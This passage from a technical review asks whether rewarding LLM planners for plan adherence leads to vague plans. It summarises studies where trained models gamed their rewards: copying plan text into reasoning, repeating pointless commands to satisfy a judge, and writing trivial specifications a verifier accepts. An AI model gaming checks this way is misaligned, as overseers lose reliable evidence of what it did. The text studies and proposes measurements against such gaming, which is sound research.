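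Each model worked under three conditions. In the first, it had no explicit plan and chose one action at a time. In the second, it wrote a plan, and the same kind of executor received it as text. In the third, a program passed the task to an executor built for one of four kinds of planning. Fixed planning allowed no revision. Sequential planning let a replanner revise or end the plan after each step. Hierarchical planning divided subgoals into smaller pieces. Search tried up to four plans and had a judge select the best run.

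On ALFWorld too, longer plans fared worse with the ordinary executor. Depending on the model, runs preserved the structure of plans with four or five steps 37% to 50% of the time, plans with six or seven steps 5% to 21% of the time, and longer plans close to 0% of the time. Some decline is almost unavoidable, because a run passes this check only if it preserves the whole structure. An executor with an independent 90% chance of keeping each step would keep all of a four-step plan 66% of the time and all of a twelve-step plan 28% of the time, without being any less faithful to the longer one.

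The purpose-built executors enforce the plan's order, so the researchers measured them by the share of planned units that each run completed. The ranges below cover the three models on ALFWorld.

| Kind of planning | Planned units per task | Adherence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5.9–6.2 | 0.86–0.93 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Sequential | 3.8–4.1 | 1.00 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Hierarchical | 10.5–13.2 | 0.79–0.85 | 0.60–0.84 |
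| Search | 3.0–3.3 | 1.00 | 0.50–0.92 |

For every model, hierarchical planning succeeded more often than sequential planning but had lower adherence, so the crossover formula applies. An adherence reward would favour the short sequential plans once *λ* passed 0.25 for Qwen, 0.32 for Gemma and 1.10 for DeepSeek. The crossovers are much lower on SWE-bench, at about 0.06 for DeepSeek and 0.12 for Qwen. Hierarchical plans fixed more bugs there, but their adherence was only 0.16 with DeepSeek and 0.27 with Qwen, while sequential plans again had perfect adherence. The SWE-bench adherence figures come from a single seed.

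High adherence did not always go with lower success. Search had near-perfect adherence and the highest success on ALFWorld for DeepSeek and Qwen. But its adherence is counted in whole candidate plans, so the score mostly measures whether the system tried the candidates it had listed. Search also had about three attempts at each task.

#### The effect of revising the plan

Sequential plans reached a perfect score partly because the replanner could change them. The adherence judge in this study, like the one Jia and colleagues built, scores the work against the revised plan. In the completion counts, the researchers likewise describe adherence as the share of the "still-needed" plan that the executor completed. Steps the replanner drops therefore do not lower the score.

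In the date example, the planner might first list the February test, the change to `parse_date` and the full test suite. If the executor changes the function first and the tests then prove slow, the replanner can drop the other two steps. The executor has then completed everything left in the plan, but only one of the three steps the overseer read. Scoring against a frozen plan would reveal the skipped steps, but it would also penalise sensible revisions.

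The sequential plans were not necessarily vacuous. Household plans such as "take the mug" and "go to the sink" are specific, and looking before deciding on the next step is sensible when the mug's location is unknown. The comparison also varies several things at once. The researchers asked the sequential planner for two to five subtasks, while the fixed planner could write up to eight and the hierarchical planner could divide the task over three levels. They told the fixed and hierarchical executors to treat each step as a hint and ignore it if it did not suit the task, but gave the sequential executor no such instruction. All runs had a limited number of actions, which long plans are more likely to exhaust. The table therefore shows which combination of plan and executor would earn the reward, but it can't separate the effect of plan length from the effect of revision.

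Adding a judge's score for plan quality might not correct the choice, because those scores were only weakly linked to success. For DeepSeek on ALFWorld, sequential plans averaged 2.84 out of 3 for quality and search plans 2.53, but search succeeded in 91% of tasks and sequential planning in 64%. For Qwen, search had the lowest quality score and the highest success rate. Success depends heavily on the executor, so this does not prove that the judge misread the plans.

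The checks of plan structure are also noisy. The rule-based checker's kappa was 0.31 with one human judge and 0.34 with the other, about as low as the 0.35 between the two judges. A reward based on this checker would therefore include many disputable decisions. A planner might reduce disputes by writing precise steps, or by writing steps that the run would satisfy under any interpretation.

The models also had a habit that resembles generic planning. Before each task, they declared which of the four kinds of planning suited it. Oota and colleagues randomly shuffled these declarations among the tasks and found that the models' own choices had no reliable advantage over the shuffled ones. The models preferred some kinds of planning but did not match them to the task in a way that helped, even though nobody had rewarded them for adherence.

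The researchers trained no models, so their results show which existing plans an adherence reward would favour, but not whether a planner would learn to write such plans, or whether it would make them vaguer as well as shorter.

### PilotRL

The training method in *PilotRL* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains a version of this incentive. The researchers trained open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on household tasks, word games and similar problems. One model acted as both planner and executor. Training had three stages and used GRPO with 16 attempts per task, with a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, as the judge.

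| Stage | Who writes the plan | What the reward includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Train the executor | DeepSeek-V3 | Format, adherence, end-to-end performance |
| 2. Train the planner | The model itself | Format, plan quality, end-to-end performance |
| 3. Train both together | The model itself | Format, end-to-end performance |

In the first stage, the judge gives each action 2 points if it fully complies with the current step of the plan, 1 if it partly complies and 0 if it does not. End-to-end performance earns 2 points for finishing the task efficiently, 1 for finishing it with detours and 0 for failing. The model can't make the plan easier at this stage, because DeepSeek-V3 wrote it. It can only learn to follow plans, which reduces what a planner would later gain from being vague.

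The incentive arises in the second stage, where the judge scores each plan from 1 to 5 on correctness, executability and standardisation. Lu and colleagues define executability as how clear and easy to follow the plan is, as indicated by how well the executor's actions match it. The judge's instructions similarly begin "Based on the agent's adherence to the global plan". Part of the planner's reward therefore rises when the executor's actions match the plan, and the planner can achieve this by writing a plan that fits whatever the executor is likely to do.

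The researchers add normalised components together, so if each component runs from 0 to 1 and the three plan scores count equally, executability carries about a third of the weight of end-to-end performance. That is more than the 0.13 at which plan V overtook plan S, but the comparison is loose because executability also covers clarity and whether the steps are reasonable. A judge that applied those criteria could give "make the needed changes" a low score even if the executor complied.

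Several other terms restrain the planner. A plan that omits guidance the executor needs should lower end-to-end performance, provided the executor depends on the plan. The correctness score should penalise misleading plans, although a judge could rate a vague plan correct because nothing in it is wrong. The model also selects from several candidate plans that it writes, using instructions that define executability as clear structure and actionable steps and don't mention adherence. Format and standardisation offer little protection because they reward a consistent form, which a generic template easily provides.

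The third stage removes both adherence and plan quality from the reward, so a vague plan no longer earns reward for being easy to follow. But a model that had already learned to write vague plans would stop only if more specific ones led to better results within its groups of attempts. Lu and colleagues kept recording the planner's quality score during this stage for one model, and it dipped before rising again. They suggest that the planner was adjusting its plans to what the executor could do. The planner could have been learning to include only feasible steps, or learning to predict what the executor would usually do. Because the score depends partly on adherence, it can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

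Frequent revision weakens the adherence requirement further. In PilotRL, the planner rewrites the remaining steps after every action, so the executor never has to follow any version of the plan for more than one step. But frequent revision also improves performance. On BabyAI, a set of navigation tasks in a simulated grid of rooms, a trained Llama model succeeded in 68% of tasks when it updated the plan after every step, 63% when it updated every two steps and 53% when it updated every five. It also needed fewer actions with frequent updates. Banning revision to make adherence more meaningful might therefore cause more tasks to fail.

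Some evidence suggests that PilotRL's plans remained useful. Leaving out the second stage, which trains the planner on plan quality, lowered average performance by 4.3% when the total amount of training was held constant, so that stage helped overall. One published plan was also specific, telling the agent to turn right, take three steps forward, turn left and go to the red ball, but a single example chosen for display can't show what the typical plan looked like.

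In the most relevant comparison, Lu and colleagues combined the rewards from all three stages from the beginning, and the model wrote its own plans throughout. This model could earn the adherence reward by changing either its actions or its plans. It performed 3.3% worse on average than the staged version. The researchers attribute the loss to conflicts between the rewards, and in particular to the model's poor ability to follow plans early in training. In the simple model above, that is also when a planner gains most from writing plans with little content. Lu and colleagues did not measure how much the plans ruled out, so vaguer plans may or may not have contributed to the loss.

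## Has this been observed in trained systems?

Researchers have documented trained models gaming rewards for plan adherence, but the models did so in how they carried out the plan, rather than in the plan itself. Evidence that a model will weaken a text to make it easier to satisfy comes from related tasks, mainly writing formal specifications for software.

### Copying the plan into the reasoning

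The most direct case is *Plan Before Search*, which trained small models to answer questions that take several searches of Wikipedia. The model first lists its sub-questions. For each one, it writes out its reasoning, issues a search query and summarises what it found. Its reward is

$$R = R_{\text{ans}} + \mathbf{1}\{R_{\text{ans}} = 0\}\,(0.1\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{plan}})$$

Here *R*_ans measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and *R*_fmt rewards correct format. The format and plan rewards count only when the answer has no words in common with the correct one. The plan reward is based on an alignment score,

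$$S = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{F1}(p_k, t_k)$$

where *K* is the number of sub-questions, *p_k* is a sub-question and *t_k* is the reasoning at that step. F1 is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. It is 0 if they share no words and 1 if they use the same words.

When the researchers used *S* itself as the plan reward, training of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model collapsed around step 90. The model copied its sub-questions word for word into its reasoning, and the critic score, which tracks reward during training, fell from 0.6 to 0.1. Copied text gets the maximum alignment score for any sub-question, so writing easier sub-questions would not have raised that score.

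A reward of at most 0.1, given only for wrong answers, could do so much damage because when all five attempts at a question were completely wrong, only the plan and format rewards could differ between them.

The researchers prevented the collapse by giving the full plan reward to any run with an alignment score above 0.25, so further copying added no reward. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 43.0% with this threshold, 42.0% with a threshold of 0.5, and 41.6% with 0.75.

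The threshold still allows a good deal of copying. In one run that the researchers published, the first sub-question is to identify the leader of the team that first crossed the interior of Greenland, and the reasoning repeats that sub-question after the words "First, I need to". By a simple word count, the overlap averages about 0.7 over the run's three steps, nearly three times the threshold. Yet the searches follow the plan and the run reaches the correct answer, so word overlap is a poor guide to whether a plan influenced the work.

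The plan reward was useful with the threshold in place. Removing the reward lowered accuracy on questions that need several searches from 37.0% to 35.3% for the base model, and from 36.9% to 34.4% for the version trained to follow instructions.

The instruction-trained version failed differently when the researchers applied reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on example runs. It produced plans in the right format, but its reasoning was generic and had little to do with the sub-questions. In one published run, the question is who sings "All I Can Think About Is Getting You Home". The plan's first step is to find who sings it, and the second is to identify the singer. The model then skips the reasoning, sends the same search query twice and names a singer who appears in none of the retrieved documents.

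The second step of that plan adds nothing to the first, so the plan looks like a product of the incentive to write empty plans. But a single run can't show that training made the plans worse. The researchers blame the model's starting point, because its outputs varied so little that it rarely produced anything training could reinforce.

The copying in *Plan Before Search* was gaming by the executor. The study did not track how specific the plans were, so it does not show that they grew vaguer.

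### Going through the motions

An agent that edits files can take actions that only look like the planned work, though it can't satisfy a plan by copying its words. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained agents that explore a task, write a workflow in stages and carry it out. Another model translates the workflow into conditions for each stage, written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Code checks some of the conditions and an LLM judge checks the rest.

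A stage earns +1 if it meets its conditions and −1 if it doesn't. The researchers multiply this score by 0.5 in successful attempts and 0.2 in failed ones, then add it to an outcome reward of +1 or −1. They use the stage scores only when every attempt at a task fails or at least 75% succeed, because outcomes alone then provide little training signal.

Wang and colleagues expected the agent to exploit the judge. If a stage called for repeated attempts at a fix, for example, the agent could run the same test several times instead. They therefore penalised pointless actions, such as running one command three times in a row, pausing, or printing fixed text.

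When a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained for 30 steps on software repairs without the penalty, it quickly learned to satisfy the judge by printing text and repeating commands that changed nothing. It repeated commands 66.8% more often than before this training, and made 18.7% more tool calls than the same model trained with the penalty. On SWE-bench Verified, it fixed 49.4% of the bugs, compared with 56.0% when trained with the penalty.

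The untrained model fixed only 44.0%, so the agent improved at the task while gaming the stage scores. A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen steady progress.

Wang and colleagues rewarded the planning text only for the final outcome and used the stage scores only for the execution phase, so training did not directly reward the planner for writing easy stages. Even so, the plans became shorter in one example they followed through the training of a larger model. The task in that example was to write text replacement rules that would generate every legal move in a chess position.

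| Training step | Stages in the plan | Stages passed | Final tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 1 of 4 |
| 40 | 7 | 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 80 | 6 | 5 | 2 of 4 |
| 120 | 5 | 5 | 4 of 4 |

The last column of the table suggests that the agent was getting better at the task. That may fully explain the results in the first three columns, which on their own would look like a planner learning to write easier plans.

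In the attempt at step 80, a loose requirement did let an error through. A chess player may not castle, which moves the king and a rook together, while the king is in check. The plan required only that the squares between the two pieces be empty and that the player still have the right to castle. The judge passed the stage even though the agent's program allowed castling out of check. Wang and colleagues trace both failed tests to this gap in the plan.

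### Generic plans without an adherence reward

If plans do become generic during training, the adherence reward may not be the cause. In *Policy-Guided Stepwise Action Planning for Controllable LLM Reasoning*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined systems whose plans are sequences of broad actions, such as analysing a problem, breaking it down or verifying a result. Two of these systems used a single sequence for most of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, although neither rewards its planner for adherence. HiAR-ICL, which retrieves its plans from a stock of templates, used the same sequence for 75.1% of the problems. DOTS, whose planner is trained on example plans, used one sequence for 77.6%.

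Zhou and colleagues built a planner called PG-HAP to avoid these fixed patterns. It chooses one action at a time for an executor that training leaves unchanged. Its reward has a term for a correct answer and a bonus for variety,

$$u_i = 1 - \frac{c_i - 1}{N - 1}$$

where *N* is the number of attempts at a problem and *c_i* is the number that use the same sequence of actions as attempt *i*. An attempt with a unique sequence gets the full bonus, and if all the attempts use one sequence, none of them gets anything.

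With the bonus, PG-HAP's most common sequence accounted for 59.1% of its runs on GSM8K. Without the bonus, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 89.5%, and the planner tended to settle on a shortcut, such as always reasoning directly. The planner was then rewarded only for correct answers, so an outcome reward can also lead to generic plans.

The best single sequence, applied to every problem, solved 89.2% of them. A planner could therefore stop adapting its plans to the problem and lose less than three percentage points of accuracy, a difference that might easily be too small to affect training.

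Rewarding variety is also a poor way to get specific plans, because the bonus compares attempts at the same problem and so rewards arbitrary differences as much as differences that suit the problem. A planner that chose at random among the permitted actions solved only 84.5% of the problems.

Reinforcement learning can produce generic reasoning even when there is no reward for plan adherence, a failure known as template collapse. A developer who found generic plans in a system trained for adherence would therefore need a comparison run without that reward to tell whether the reward had caused them.

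### Specifications that are easy to prove

The strongest evidence that a model will weaken a text to make it easier to satisfy comes from formal verification. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) trained models to write specifications for existing programs in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier. A specification includes preconditions, which state what inputs the program accepts, and postconditions, which state what it guarantees about the output. The verifier tries to prove that the program meets its specification. It never accepts a false statement, though it sometimes fails to prove a true one.

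The specification corresponds to a plan, the program to a trajectory, and the verifier to an adherence scorer. In the date parser example, both the faulty program and the corrected one satisfy the postcondition "the output is a date or an error message", but only the corrected one satisfies "03/04/2026 becomes 3 April".

Yan and colleagues first rewarded a model for writing specifications that compiled and passed the verifier. As training continued, more of the specifications passed, but a shrinking share were at least as strong as a reference specification for the same program. The model had learned to omit clauses that the verifier couldn't prove and to write trivial specifications.

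This setup closely resembles training a planner with a fixed executor. The program was fixed and the verifier rejected false claims, so the model could increase its reward only by writing specifications that were more accurate or that claimed less.

To stop the decline, the researchers added a reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference. The verifier checks two implications:

$$\text{Pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow \text{Pre}_{\text{new}}, \qquad \text{Pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (\text{Post}_{\text{new}} \Rightarrow \text{Post}_{\text{ref}})$$

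The new specification must accept every input that the reference accepts, and its guarantees must imply the reference's guarantees on those inputs. Popper allowed this kind of comparison, because the new specification must also forbid every output that the reference forbids. The added reward slightly lowered the share that passed the verifier but greatly improved their quality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the references, so people did not have to write one for each program.

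The verification reward may have discouraged ambitious specifications even then. In 128 attempts at each program, the main model found a new and meaningful postcondition for about 8% of programs. A variant trained without the verification reward did so for more than 17%, although somewhat fewer of its specifications passed the verifier.

*SpecRL* (2026) uses a reward that needs no reference. It also requires specifications to pass the verifier, but then scores them by the share of a set of tests that they reject. A trivial specification rejects few tests, so it earns little reward. Like plan content, the score rewards a text for what it excludes, and the verifier keeps the model from excluding what the program does.

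Writing a specification differs from planning mainly in that the model can read the whole program first. A planner has to predict what the executor will do, so it has more reason to be vague, and its vagueness is more often legitimate.

### Accurate answers with less to say

Rewarding a model for factual precision, the share of its claims that are true, creates a similar incentive. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that an answer with one correct fact is far easier to produce than an answer with fifty, although both have perfect precision. Similarly, a model rewarded for following its plan is less likely to fail if the plan has one safe step instead of ten demanding ones.

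Their results only partly support this worry. They first had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write ten answers to each question, then fine-tuned it on the most precise one. This raised the model's precision from 45.0% to 55.9% but also made it say less, and the average number of correct claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

They then continued with reinforcement learning. They warn in the introduction that a reward for factuality alone produces much shorter and less detailed answers, but their own comparison of rewards shows the opposite. The last column of the table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

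| Reward | Precision | Correct claims per answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| Precision, detail and relevance | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

The formula for the precision reward may explain why detail did not fall. The reward is *F*/(*T* + 1), where *F* is the number of correct claims and *T* is the total number of claims. A single correct claim scores 0.50, while fifty correct claims score 0.98. The researchers added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but it also gives the model a reason not to write very short answers.

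The model also raised its score by adding true statements that had little to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for the number of correct claims made the problem worse. Precision and detail both rose, but the judge preferred the new answers only 36.9% of the time.

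To fix this, the researchers added a reward for relevance and general quality, which the model earned when an LLM judge preferred its answer to a reference model's. This raised the preference rate to 54.4%. When they also added a large reward for detail, the rate fell to 45.7%.

A reward for detailed plans could fail in the same way. The plan for the date bug might grow to twenty accurate steps about opening files and saving changes without adding any detail about the parser. The comparison is limited, though, because an executor can make a plan come true by following it, which a model can't do with a factual claim. Chen and colleagues also relied on automatic checks of the claims, with no human validation.

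### Grading criteria that poor answers meet

Loose requirements can appear even when their author has nothing to gain from them. In some training methods, an LLM writes a rubric, a list of criteria for answering a particular request, and a second model is rewarded according to the share of criteria its answer meets. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric for a question about the capital of France. The rubric checked only that the answer named Paris, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia received full marks.

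Their method looks for such gaps before training. One model writes a deliberately bad answer that meets every criterion, and a judge confirms that the defect is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric until the bad answer loses marks. This continues for up to seven rounds.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers, one known to be better than the other. With ties counted as half, the original rubrics favoured the better answer 70.1% of the time and the revised ones 77.1%. The revised rubrics averaged 4.66 criteria instead of 4.36 on one group of tests, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria rather than more of them. When the first model only described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers, the figure rose to just 71.7%.

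An attacker could use the same procedure on a plan. Plan S requires a test for 29 February, so the attacker could write a trajectory that adds a special case for that day to `parse_date`. The trajectory would complete every step, but `parse_date` would still read 03/04/2026 as 4 March. The planner could rule out this error by also requiring a test for 03/04/2026.

The researchers also trained three models using the rubrics as a reward. The revised rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, but the original rubrics usually improved the models too, despite their gaps.

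The rubric writer was not rewarded when answers passed, so it had no incentive to keep the criteria loose. The bad answers also came from a model told to find gaps, not one that had found them while training for a higher score. The study therefore shows that an LLM often writes requirements that poor work can meet, but it does not show that training would make those requirements looser.

### The experiment that is missing

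None of these studies both trained a planner with a reward for adherence and tracked how specific its plans became. PilotRL included adherence in the planner's reward, but Lu and colleagues did not measure what the plans ruled out. Yan and colleagues measured the strength of specifications during training, but their model was describing programs that had already been written.

A direct test would train several copies of one planner on the same tasks with the same fixed executor, varying only the weight on adherence, with values such as 0, 0.1 and 0.5. Before training, the researchers would record what the executor does without a plan on a separate set of tasks. At regular intervals during training, each planner would write plans for those separate tasks. The researchers would freeze the plans before execution and record their content, the executor's adherence to them, and its success.

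If the adherence reward produces vacuous plans, then as its weight rises, plans should lose more content and adherence should improve. If plans lose just as much content with a weight of 0, the loss has another cause, such as the fixed patterns that Zhou and colleagues found.

Less content in the plans would not by itself prove gaming, because the planner might be dropping steps that the executor can't carry out. The researchers could check which steps disappear. A planner that is only becoming more realistic should keep helpful steps that the executor usually completes when asked but seldom takes on its own. If the planner drops such steps and the success rate falls, it is giving up useful guidance for a higher adherence score.

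A second set of runs could train the executor at the same time, to see whether it learns to follow specific plans before the planner stops writing them.

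## How can one measure whether a plan says anything?

To find out whether training makes plans emptier, researchers would have to measure the content of many plans. They could check a plan against runs made without it, change the plan's text while keeping the run the same, have a reader predict the run from the plan, or try to identify which task the plan was written for. They could also ask an LLM judge how specific the plan is, which takes the least work but is open to manipulation.

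### Comparing the plan with unplanned runs

The baseline test estimates how often the executor would satisfy a plan it had never read:

1. Freeze the plan before the executor starts work.
2. Run the executor several times with the plan and several times without it.
3. Mix the records together, remove any mention of the plan, and have one judge score every run against it.
4. Subtract the pass rate of the unplanned runs from the pass rate of the planned ones.

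In the illustrative figures for the date bug, plan V (look into the issue, make the needed changes, check that they work) has an adherence of 0.98. Runs without a plan satisfy it just as often, so the difference is 0. Plan S (a test for 29 February, a change to `parse_date` alone, the full test suite) has an adherence of 0.60, compared with 0.10 for runs without a plan, so the difference is 0.50. Only plan S changed what the executor did, even though plan V has the higher adherence.

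If the executor follows the plan with probability *f* and otherwise works as usual, the difference is

$$A - q = f(1 - q).$$

The difference is large only when the executor follows the plan and the plan rules out most of what the executor would otherwise do. Dividing the difference by 1 − *q* gives *f*, which is 0.56 for plan S. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement in the same way. The division is unreliable for nearly empty plans, though. If 99 of 100 planned runs satisfied plan V instead of 98, the estimate of *f* would jump from 0 to 0.5.

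Subtracting the score earned without the plan also removes the benefit of padding a plan with steps that no run could fail. If an executor completes two of four demanding steps with the plan and one without it, adding four such steps raises the score with the plan from 0.50 to 0.75 and the score without it from 0.25 to 0.625. The difference therefore falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

#### How many runs are enough

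With 20 unplanned runs, the smallest nonzero pass rate is 1/20, which corresponds to 4.3 bits. If no run passes, the formula gives infinite content, but the true pass rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, so the plan has at least 2.8 bits and perhaps far more.

| Unplanned runs | Estimated content if one run passes | Minimum content if none passes (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.3 bits | 2.8 bits |
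| 100 | 6.6 bits | 5.1 bits |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 8.4 bits |

Twenty runs are enough to distinguish plan V from most plans with real content, but not to distinguish a plan with 8 bits from one with 15. Plan S has a 12% chance of getting no passes in 20 runs, and would then look the same as a much more restrictive plan. This limit matters little for detecting empty plans, but it matters much more if a developer wants to reward the planner for each additional bit.

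If the steps are independent, a developer can get more information from the same runs by measuring each step separately and adding up the bits. Each of plan S's three steps occurs in at least a fifth of unplanned runs, so 20 runs are enough to estimate roughly how often each one occurs.

The judge's mistakes limit how high a plan can measure, no matter how many runs are used. If the judge wrongly passes one unplanned run in 20, no plan will measure much above 4.3 bits. The test also takes a lot of compute. A developer can reuse one set of unplanned runs for every plan written for the same task, but has to replace the set whenever training changes the executor.

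A bad plan can still get a high score. The planner could add the step "print the word *ready* before editing", which the executor would never do unprompted and would almost always do when asked. The difference would be close to 1, even though the step doesn't help with the repair.

### Changing the plan while the run stays the same

Another test takes less computation because it needs only one run. It comes from model checking, in which a program determines whether a model of a hardware or software system has a stated property. A major practical problem with this technique, according to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), is that a system can pass the check without meeting the requirement its engineers had in mind.

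Kupferman and Vardi give the standard example in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking*, which is the property "every request is eventually followed by a grant". A system that never sends a request satisfies this property because it leaves no request unanswered. They call such a success vacuous, and credit Beer and colleagues with a method for detecting it automatically.

The method looks for parts of the property that make no difference. *LASA* (2025), which uses language models to generate security properties for computer chips, gives the formal definition: a system satisfies a property vacuously if it satisfies the property and some part of the property does not affect the result. A checker can't try every possible replacement for a part, so it tries the most demanding one, which is "false". In the example,

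$$G(\text{request} \rightarrow F\,\text{grant}) \quad \text{becomes} \quad G(\text{request} \rightarrow \text{false}),$$

where *G* means "at all times" and *F* means "eventually". The new formula states that no request ever occurs. If the system satisfies that formula too, the grant made no difference to the original result.

An adherence judge usually has one recorded run rather than a model of everything the executor could do. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) adapts the definition to a single recorded run. The run satisfies a specification vacuously if it still passes after the checker replaces one of the specification's conditions with "false".

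The same substitution reveals two kinds of empty wording in plans. One is a condition that never arises. If a plan for the date bug includes "if the test suite fails, undo the change" and the suite passes, the executor has complied with that step, but it would also have complied with "if the test suite fails, delete the repository". The other is an escape clause. If a step is "write a failing test, or adjust as needed", a developer can replace "write a failing test" with something impossible, and the judge will still pass any run that made some adjustment.

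An unused condition may be a sensible precaution, so it isn't necessarily a fault. The result applies only to that run, and the instruction to undo the change could matter a great deal in another.

#### Steps without conditions

Most plans are lists of steps that the executor must all complete, and replacing any of them with something impossible makes the whole plan fail. The formal test therefore finds nothing wrong with a list, even if every step on it is trivial. A more useful change is to swap a detail for a rival of the same kind that the executor did not carry out. For a run that satisfied plan S, a developer could make these changes one at a time:

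- "29 February" becomes "31 April".
- "Change only `parse_date`" becomes "change only `format_date`".
- "Run the full test suite" becomes "run no existing tests".

Each change should turn a pass into a fail. If the judge still passes the run, either the original wording was too loose or the judge ignored it. A person can tell which by reading a few of these cases. Plan V has almost nothing to swap, since "make the needed changes" specifies no file, function, test or order of work.

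Deleting a step from a plan is a limited test because it can't turn a pass into a fail. A run that satisfies every step also satisfies any shorter list of the same steps. Deleting a step can turn a fail into a pass, which shows which step caused the failure. By contrast, deleting an escape clause such as "or adjust as needed" should turn a pass into a fail if the run depended on it.

*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* calls a specification inherently vacuous if someone could simplify it without changing its meaning, or equivalently, if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. A plan step such as "read the issue" has a similar fault, because removing it wouldn't change which runs pass or fail. A single run can't reveal this, so a developer would have to delete each step in turn and rescore a large set of runs, including failures.

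The altered-text test requires one more judgement for each change and no new runs, so developers could apply it to existing training runs. Its main weakness is that it measures whether the plan's wording affects the verdict, not whether the plan affected the work. A plan that lists the executor's habits would do very well because the run would fail if any detail were changed, even though the executor would have done the same work without the plan.

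### Predicting the run from the plan

Another approach is to measure how well a reader can predict the run from the plan, because an overseer who approves a plan wants to know what the executor will do. Researchers developed this method for explanations. In an example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect the model to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model works.

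They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Other prompts to the same two models produce related questions that the explanation should help a reader to answer.
3. A reader infers the model's answer to each related question from the explanation, or marks the question as impossible to infer.
4. The model answers the related questions, and the researchers compare its answers with the reader's predictions.

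*Precision* is the share of predictions that match the model's answers. *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between the questions the reader could answer from the explanation, so it is higher when those questions are more diverse.

Precision averaged 80% on yes-or-no questions that require several facts, where guessing would give about 50%. It averaged 89% when the task was to choose the better of two replies. To check the method, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

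Precision was almost uncorrelated with how convincing people found the explanations (about 0.02), while people's ratings of the same explanations correlated with each other at about 0.38. If the same is true of plans, an overseer can't tell from a convincing plan whether the executor will do what it describes.

Precision was also unrelated to generality, so a developer would have to measure both. The formula for precision leaves out questions that the reader could not answer, and readers could infer an answer to only about 59% of the yes-or-no questions, even though the models had written them to be answerable from the explanations. An explanation that supports one safe prediction and nothing else can therefore have perfect precision. From plan V, for example, a reader could correctly predict that the executor will look at some code, but could not answer questions about files, functions or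 tests.

Plans differ from yes-or-no answers because many runs can satisfy the same plan. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) extends the method to tasks with many acceptable outputs. The reader infers a set of possible outputs, and the prediction is correct if the actual output is in it. A prediction counts only if this set is much smaller than the set of all outputs. Otherwise, a vague explanation could get perfect precision by allowing every output, just as plan V gets near-perfect adherence.

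#### Picking the run out of a line-up

For open-ended tasks, Chen and colleagues also suggested mixing the model's real output with fake ones and having a reader pick out the real one. A developer could easily adapt this to plans by showing a reader the plan and ten runs on the same task, nine of them from an executor that had no plan, and asking which run the plan guided.

Suppose the guided run satisfies the plan, and the reader chooses at random among all the runs that do. With plan V, nearly every run qualifies and the reader is right 10.2% of the time, barely better than guessing. With plan S, the average is 65%. The general formula for *n* runs is

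$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1 - (1 - q)^n}{nq}.$$

The result of a line-up depends on the executor's usual behaviour, because the other nine runs are examples of it. Asking the reader questions about a single run can give a different result. A list of the executor's habits will help a reader who has never watched the executor, but not one who has already studied ten of its unplanned runs. Developers should therefore use the first kind of reader to find out whether the plan informs a newcomer, and the second to find out whether it changes the work.

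Chen and colleagues warn that their results depend on which questions the LLM happens to write. Questions that can be answered without the plan, such as "Will the executor edit a file?", would make every plan look informative, so each set of questions also needs to be given to a reader who has not read the plan, for comparison.

A language model can do some of the reading. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4's inferences agreed with people's (kappa 0.49) almost as well as people's agreed with each other (0.50). Neither figure is high, and agreement between people fell to 0.27 on the task of choosing between replies.

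### Matching the plan to its task

A generic plan can do well on all of the measures so far if it has demanding steps, such as writing a failing test before any edit. To detect such a plan, a developer can shuffle the plans for many tasks and see whether anyone can match each plan to its task.

Research on reasoning provides a way to automate the matching. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language models as agents that write out their reasoning before they act. The tasks included mathematics problems, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets) and FrozenLake (in which the agent crosses a slippery grid). They found that the reasoning could become almost the same for every task without looking repetitive, and called this failure *template collapse*.

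Developers commonly monitor reasoning through its entropy, which measures how varied it is. Entropy has two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

Here *Z* is the reasoning and *X* is the input, which includes the task and everything that has happened so far. The total variety in the reasoning is *H*(*Z*) = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *H*(*Z* | *X*). The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Z*) measures how much the reasoning depends on the input, and *H*(*Z* | *X*) measures how much it varies when the input stays the same. The usual monitors track only *H*(*Z* | *X*).

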